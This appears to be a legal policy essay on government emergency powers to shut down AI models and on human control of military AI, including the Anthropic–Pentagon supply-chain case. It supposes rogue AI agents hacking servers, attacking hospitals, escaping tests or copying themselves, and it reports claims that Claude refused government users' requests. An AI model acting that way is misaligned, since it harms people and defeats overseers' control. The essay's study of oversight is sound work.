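The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but emergencies have long been an exception. The R Street Institute's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* opens with a city fire that officials can stop by tearing down the houses at its edge. American courts have traditionally let officials do this without paying the owners.

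Two wartime cases suggest that whether the government owes compensation for a shutdown depends on whether it takes control of the property. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful metals. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had neither occupied the mines nor used them. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Court required compensation. An order to stop running a model resembles the closing of the gold mines. If officials took over a developer's data centre and ran it themselves, the government would probably have to pay.

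The company's best argument is fairness. The Supreme Court has said that the government shouldn't make a few people bear costs that the whole public ought to share. If the alarm was false and the company had done nothing wrong, its loss looks like such a cost. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue during an 18-day shutdown. But the gold mine owners had done nothing wrong either, and they lost their case, so a company could not count on winning.

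### Free speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech since the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A year later, another court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

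It is less clear whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Developers can argue that people chose the training data and shaped the model's answers. Users can also argue that the Constitution protects the right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

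The government has the better First Amendment argument when it halts an agent that is breaking into servers. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Likewise, an order to halt the agent would be aimed at the hacking, even if the same model also writes essays.

The company's argument is much stronger when officials fear what a model might tell people, as in the reported worry that Fable 5 would help hackers. Such an order restricts information because of its content, and courts are very reluctant to allow this in advance. The government would still have a serious reply, because working attack code can do harm as soon as someone runs it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, partly because Congress had acted on security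 grounds unrelated to what users posted.

### Can one state switch off a model for everyone?

Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state order there could cut off access to a model for people in Ohio and Japan. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden such commerce too heavily. This limit still leaves states room to act. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

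California could therefore probably order a company to stop serving Californians, or to halt an agent running on machines in the state. An order to stop inference in Texas for customers in Ohio would be harder to defend. A judge might weigh the benefit to California against the burden elsewhere, and would ask why a narrower order wouldn't work. If the company couldn't separate its Californian users from the rest, it might have to shut down everywhere anyway, as Anthropic did in June.

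Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, would give states less room to act. In an article on Notice & Comment, he argues that only the federal government is responsible for the country's economic and political stability, and that Congress's failure to act doesn't justify states stepping in. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* replies that Washington shouldn't control everything states do about AI, particularly when it has failed to act. It cites the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers not given to the federal government.

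Congress could settle much of this by preempting, or overriding, state law. It has done so for aviation, railways, and food and drug safety, as Adam Thierer noted in his testimony at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads." The Trump administration has released a national AI framework to replace separate state standards, according to the Cato Institute, but the framework cannot override state law unless Congress acts. Preemption would keep companies from having to obey contradictory orders. But if Congress barred state shutdown orders without creating a federal one, no official at any level would have clear power to act.

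### Governors and legislatures

In most disasters the governor is in charge. State laws typically let governors restrict movement, redirect money and suspend regulations. California's law also lets the governor commandeer private property if the state pays a reasonable price. It lists cyberterrorism as an example of an emergency. An AI acting by itself may not count as cyberterrorism, but the law could still cover it because the list is not exhaustive.

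Many US governors have less emergency power than they did in 2020. In 2021, after the Covid-19 lockdowns, state lawmakers proposed more than 300 measures to limit governors' emergency powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) counts 16 states, with about 43% of the population, where power has shifted from governors to legislatures. Some declarations now expire after as little as ten days, and some states forbid governors to close businesses in an emergency. Depending on its wording, such a ban might stop a governor from closing a data centre while an AI agent running there was attacking hospitals.

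Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the new limits go too far, because part-time legislatures can't manage a crisis. He would have legislatures meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency, require fuller reports, and let lawmakers change a single order without ending the whole response. His objection to short time limits is less convincing for AI than for floods, because pausing an agent usually takes much less time than rebuilding a town.

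Thirty-five state constitutions give legislatures emergency powers of their own. These "continuity of government" clauses follow a template that the federal government circulated during the Cold War. They typically let lawmakers fill vacant offices quickly and take other steps to keep the government working after an enemy attack. Legislatures have rarely used the clauses, and courts haven't said what triggers them, so Frazier (2024) calls on scholars in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* to settle what they mean before an emergency.

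An AI that attacked a state on a foreign government's orders might qualify as an enemy, but one that had escaped from a test might not. Washington State voters widened their clause in 2019 to cover catastrophic incidents such as earthquakes, and other states could do the same. The clauses would be most useful if an AI had disabled the government, but they are a doubtful basis for ordering a company to switch off a model.

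### Does fear of AI make emergency powers normal?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by Cato in October, Frazier (2026) warns that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could normalise the use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). His speech has no legal effect, but it might make a presidential declaration of emergency seem less drastic.

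The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined Roberts's passage on emergency laws, has complained in a speech that "everything is an emergency", according to Somin's *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2026).

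One argument for acting early is that by the time officials have proof, the agent may have copied itself. Under the rule for acting given earlier, even a small chance of disaster can justify a shutdown. Governments also need years to hire experts and write good procedures. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make this argument in a LawAI essay. They recommend "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need.

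Frazier's warning applies mainly to using a power in advance, rather than to creating one in advance. A statute that Congress debates before an emergency can include limits that nobody would take the time to draft during an attack. Without such a statute, officials will use whatever existing law they can. The Commerce Department did so in June under export rules, and it didn't need to declare a national emergency, so no reform of the National Emergencies Act would have restrained it. Still, with more than 40 emergencies in force, Frazier has good reason to doubt that officials will leave a new power unused for long.

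### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

People who support emergency powers often also want strict conditions on them. Writing on Notice & Comment, one group of scholars defends its proposed test for courts but limits it to democracies where judges actively review emergency measures and the measures expire. The table lists the main safeguards, with rough estimates of the delay each would cause in an AI emergency.

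| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Orders based on rumour or politics | Perhaps an hour of legal work, but it blocks the order entirely if the wording misses the event |
| Time limit | Orders that outlast the danger | None at first; each renewal takes some work |
| Prompt court review | Unlawful or mistaken orders | None if it follows the order; hours if a judge must approve first |
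| Report to the legislature | Secrecy | None if it is due afterwards |
| Least restrictive measure | Needless harm to bystanders | Hours, unless officials can order a short pause while they compare options |
| Compensation | Careless orders and unfair losses | None directly, though officials may hesitate over the bill |

Time limits, court review after the fact and reporting requirements add little burden, so a shutdown law without them is hard to justify. Suppose a false alarm costs a company and its customers $20 million a day. If the courts take 55 days to overturn the order, as they did in the steel seizure case, the total is $1.1 billion. If the government must justify the order to a judge within three days and fails, the total is $60 million. The order takes effect equally fast in both cases. If a judge had to approve it first, the AI agent could keep acting in the meantime.

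Several proposals in the U.S. Congress would put time limits on national emergencies. The ARTICLE ONE Act would require Congress to approve a declaration after 30 days, and an earlier version passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. H.R. 3908 sets the limit at 20 days on which each chamber is in session, which could take well over a month. H.R. 10132, which also concerns congressional approval of emergencies, has been in House committees since August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10132 (119th)*, 2026). All of these periods are too long for AI shutdowns, and a limit of a week or two would be better.

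POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recommends that presidents explain why they declared an emergency and how long they expect it to last, then update Congress every six months. A report on an AI shutdown should come within days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Narrow triggers are the hardest safeguard to get right. David Carrillo says on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 214* that emergency powers need definitions and time limits, but that both are very hard to write. Requiring less proof for a brief pause than for a long shutdown, as suggested earlier, would make the exact wording of the trigger matter less. The duty to choose the least restrictive measure could also begin after the pause, once officials have had time to learn which measures would work.

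Compensation is the most contentious issue. If the government paid for every shutdown, a careless developer could profit from its own failure, and officials might wait too long to order one. Paying only when the order turned out to be unjustified and the company had behaved reasonably would avoid most of these problems. It would also give companies a reason to comply with an order before challenging it.

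### The European test

Courts in Europe already require something close to the least restrictive measure. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, a government that restricts speech must show that the measure had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and was "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity includes proportionality, which means the harm to people's rights must not be excessive for the benefit. Judges apply a similar test to restrictions on property. American judges require a measure to be this closely matched to its aim only in some cases, such as when the government restricts speech because of its content.

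Bystanders also have stronger legal protection in Europe. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Turkish man who had lost access to his academic website when a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to block one page. The Turkish court hadn't looked for a narrower method or considered the effect on other users. A hospital's patients or staff might make a similar argument if a shutdown cut off information they relied on.

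In a war or an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", governments can suspend some of these rights, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Britain did this after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the Court accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against Britain, because the measure applied only to foreigners when some British citizens posed the same threat. A European order that cut people off from a model by nationality, as the American one did in June, might fail for the same reason. But the judgment came more than seven years after the first detentions, so in a fast emergency it would mostly be up to government lawyers to apply the test before the minister signs the order.

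## Which decisions must stay with people when the state itself uses AI?

In a war or security crisis, a government may run the AI system itself, so the officials who oversee it work for the people who want to use it. American policy requires that a person carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and that commanders be able to exercise judgement over conventional force. Neither requirement does much to limit the warnings and recommendations a machine might give those people first.

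### Nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their countries' first joint statement of this kind. But they didn't define human control or agree on how to check it, and the statement isn't a treaty, so either government could drop it without breaking a law. Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpile, took no part in the statement.

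A month later Congress put a related principle into the annual defence act. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A person must therefore take some action, such as turning a key, and a system that launched unless someone objected would violate the policy. However, the section sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. A 2023 bill sponsored by Ted Lieu and others would have barred federal spending on any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

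Section 1638 covers how people carry out the president's decision on using nuclear weapons and how they check that an order is genuine, but not the information the president receives before deciding. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, promising a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Because Section 1638 omits "informing", it would allow an AI to judge whether an attack was real and rank the possible responses, while the president still formally decided.

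An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detection and briefing use up much of that time. A president who sees on a screen that an attack is "97% likely" has full authority but hardly any time or information to question the number, which is close to the worst case for automation bias.

### What Stanislav Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

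Some rough, invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. On those figures alone, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 9%. Now suppose only one real attack in 20 would look as small as five missiles, while false alarms usually look small. The chance falls to about 0.5%. Petrov knew what an attack ought to look like, and the satellite system's designers had not built that knowledge into it.

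The case is still weak evidence that people make nuclear weapons safe. Petrov later said he had been about 50% sure, and a coin toss would have given the right answer half the time. He also controlled no weapons, so his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had not. His story is famous because he was right. The crew of the USS Vincennes also overruled their system and killed everyone on an airliner.

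Petrov's case supports giving the person on duty a second source of evidence and permission to disagree with the first. His superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log, which probably made other officers less willing to disagree.

### Directive 3000.09

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Biden administration rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

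This doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The US government says the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the directive. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he gave the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun. If too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them. About 40 militaries have used weapons with this kind of autonomy since the 1980s.

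The directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand, and clear procedures for switching a weapon on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt, including ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review.

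Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must also tell Congress when it uses the waiver. But in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left the directive in place while telling officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute, including the directive's review process.

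The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. According to Horowitz, separate rules on the use of force, tied to the law of war, keep people involved in decisions on the battlefield. Neither set of rules does much to govern software that only advises. Horowitz worries less about rogue drones than about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much, because the training and procedures that restrain soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to them. A general who approves a target from a machine's list has formally exercised judgement, but so had the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

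### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI could do so much with data.

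Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. Horowitz thinks Anthropic was right about the limits of models like Claude, and that the Pentagon wasn't asking for such weapons. So the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to rule out a use.

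On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March and allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

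Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
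| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government objected to a refused contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could reach into models already running on military systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his negotiator had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers also conceded that no statute supported the order for contractors to cut all ties with the company.

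Judge Gregory Katsas drew different conclusions from much the same history in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred its use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that it would work when needed. Lin had considered both episodes and given them little weight. The refusals she examined involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the military operation.

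Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the military needs new versions and the company trains each one. Its good intentions didn't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to require deception, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described quite different threats.

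For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude and keep it out of its contractors' work for the department, but it can't ban them from all business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as open in mid-November.

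The Pentagon had also claimed urgency, which under the 2018 act lets it act before hearing from the company. But letting Claude stay on military networks for up to 180 days casts doubt on that claim. The department might reply that it needed to stop relying on Claude for new work at once but couldn't safely remove existing software in the middle of operations. That is plausible, and it shows how hard it would be for the state to switch off an AI system it had come to depend on.

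### May a supplier set limits in an emergency?

The government's best argument is about command. Voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a company's chief executive, and a commander under attack has no time to consult one. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An exception that takes 15 minutes to approve is useless against a missile that arrives in ten. A military that used five suppliers' models might also face five sets of limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

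Anthropic's best argument is that the company that trained a model knows better than most generals where it fails, and that warning about those failures isn't an attempt to command the army. "Lawful" is also a weak safeguard when the government interprets the law in secret. And a supplier that states its limits openly lets the state buy elsewhere, which Amodei offered to help it do. Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers might then keep quiet about their doubts, and officials would know less about the tools they were using in an emergency.

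Both arguments are strong, but they apply at different times. Before the state signs a contract, a supplier should be free to refuse a use, and the state should be free to choose another supplier but not to punish the one that refused. Once an operation has begun, the supplier shouldn't be able to change the model or require a phone call for an exception. If Michael described them accurately, real-time exceptions were the weakest part of Anthropic's position. If a limit might need an exception in a crisis, the contract should state both the limit and the exception.

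A supplier's limits can't protect the public for long, because the state can find a more willing company or download a model that has no supplier to object. Congress could apply the same two limits to every model the military uses, and voters could hold its members responsible for those limits.

### The double black box

People outside the government can't easily tell whether it is keeping to such limits. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who worked at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, explains why in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of that name. The first box is official secrecy. The second, inside it, is the AI system, whose designers often can't explain how it reached a conclusion. Even government insiders know only some of what is secret. A Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing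 about a counter-terrorism operation.

The public can't see these uses of AI, so Deeks would have the president personally approve the riskiest ones, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. She models this on the law on covert action, which lets a president who has no time for a written decision act first, but requires the president to put the decision in writing within 48 hours. An AI rule could include the same exception for emergencies.

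Congress could also stop paying for a system until it was accurate enough. Allies that share intelligence or fight alongside the United States could ask how a system works and refuse to cooperate if they disliked the answer. Employees of the companies that build these systems could report abuses. Deeks expects little from the courts, though she thinks judges on the secret surveillance court could ask hard questions when officials rely on AI to justify a warrant.

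Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, objected that most of this opens only the outer box. An official can tell a committee everything they know and still not know why a system chose one target over another. Deeks largely agreed, but she thinks officials who expect to be asked why will have a reason to buy systems that offer some explanation, though she admits the explanation may be made up.

Building the law into the system instead would still require programmers to interpret it. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit using the same driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Speed limits are among the clearest laws, while the law of war requires a judgment about whether the expected harm to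 civilians is excessive. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves this kind of judgment to whoever configures the system.

Most of Deeks's substitutes work before or after a crisis. A president might approve a type of cyber operation months before the system carries one out in seconds. Congress would then learn of the conflict only after it had started. Deeks chose autonomous cyber tools as a case study partly because they show how quickly Congress could lose its role in decisions about using force.

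### Who could order the state to stop?

The president and the commanders responsible for an American military system can order it shut off. Nobody outside the executive branch can do so quickly. Congress can cut off funding, but the president can veto the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would bind companies, and the official who would use its powers also works for the president. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

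A judge could in theory issue an injunction, as one did against Truman's steel seizure. That seizure was public, but someone who wanted to stop a secret system would have to find out about it, prove that it had harmed them, and overcome the government's privilege to withhold state secrets. Judges are also reluctant to interfere during a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, it warned against "judicial management" of how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That case was only about buying software, and an order to stop using an AI system in the middle of a battle would be much harder to get.

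The supplier can't do it either, at least in Claude's case. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on military systems ends when it hands over the model, and no one answered the company's evidence that it can't shut a model down after that. A developer can still refuse to supply the next version.

Someone inside the institution that wants to use a system must therefore have the power to stop it in time. Congress could require each high-risk system to have a named officer authorized in advance to suspend it. That officer should report to someone other than the commander who needs the results, and the relevant committees of Congress should be told within days of any suspension or any decision to overrule one. This kind of independence is fragile. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

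The officer would also need to know what happens after a stop. A headquarters would work more slowly for some hours if the officer suspended software that recommends targets. But suspending a ship's missile defence during an attack could kill the crew, so the safe fallback there is a mode in which people choose the targets, and the crew would have to practise using it.
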